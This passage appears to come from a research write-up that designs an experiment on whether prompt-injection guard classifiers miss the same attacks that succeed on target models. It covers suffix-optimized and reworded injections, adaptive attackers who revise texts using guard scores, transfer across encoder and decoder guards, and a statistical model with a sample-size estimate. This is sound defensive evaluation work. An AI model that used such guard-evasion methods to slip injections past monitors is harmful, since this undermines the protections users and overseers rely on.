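For each user task, the attacker would start from one plain injection and make two versions, one with a suffix optimized on the target and one that a language model has reworded for the same target. The guards should also score the plain injection, to show whether the suffix or the rewording changed the verdict. Setting the thresholds requires clean documents of the same kind and length.

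Attackers without feedback from the guard would submit these texts as they are, and the ratio $R$ would summarize the result. Other attackers would use the guard's verdict or score to revise their texts, and their results should be plotted as end-to-end success against the number of attempts. The texts that succeed should then be tested unchanged on the other guards. If texts found by searching against one encoder also pass a retrained encoder but the decoder blocks them, architecture matters. If both block them, retraining the guard in private would protect as well as changing its architecture.

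Most importantly, the researcher should publish the outcome for every attack: the guard's score, whether the attack worked on each target, and which plain injection it came from. Averages can't be recombined into joint rates afterwards. With individual outcomes, one could fit a model such as

$$\operatorname{logit} P(M_{ag} = 1) = \alpha_g + \beta S_a + \gamma\, S_a D_g + u_a$$

for each target. Here $M_{ag}$ is 1 if guard $g$ misses attack $a$, $S_a$ is 1 if the attack works on that target, and $D_g$ is 1 if the guard is a decoder. The term $\alpha_g$ allows for stricter and laxer guards, and $u_a$ for attacks that are hard for every guard. A positive $\beta$ means that encoder guards tend to miss the attacks that work. A positive $\gamma$ means that this tendency is stronger in decoder guards, which is what the argument for mixing architectures predicts.

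The term $u_a$ is important. In the suffix study's similar model, fitted to 990,000 suffix-request pairs for each chat model, adding terms for individual requests and suffixes raised the share of variation explained from at most 5% to between 61% and 79%. Ten rewordings of one injection are therefore far from ten independent attacks, and treating them as independent will overstate the certainty of the results.

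The experiment would also have to be much larger than Biswas's. Suppose a guard misses 20% of attacks, 40% of all attacks work on the target, and the true ratio is 1.2. The experiment would need about 1,200 unrelated attacks to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that ratio from independence at the 5% significance level.
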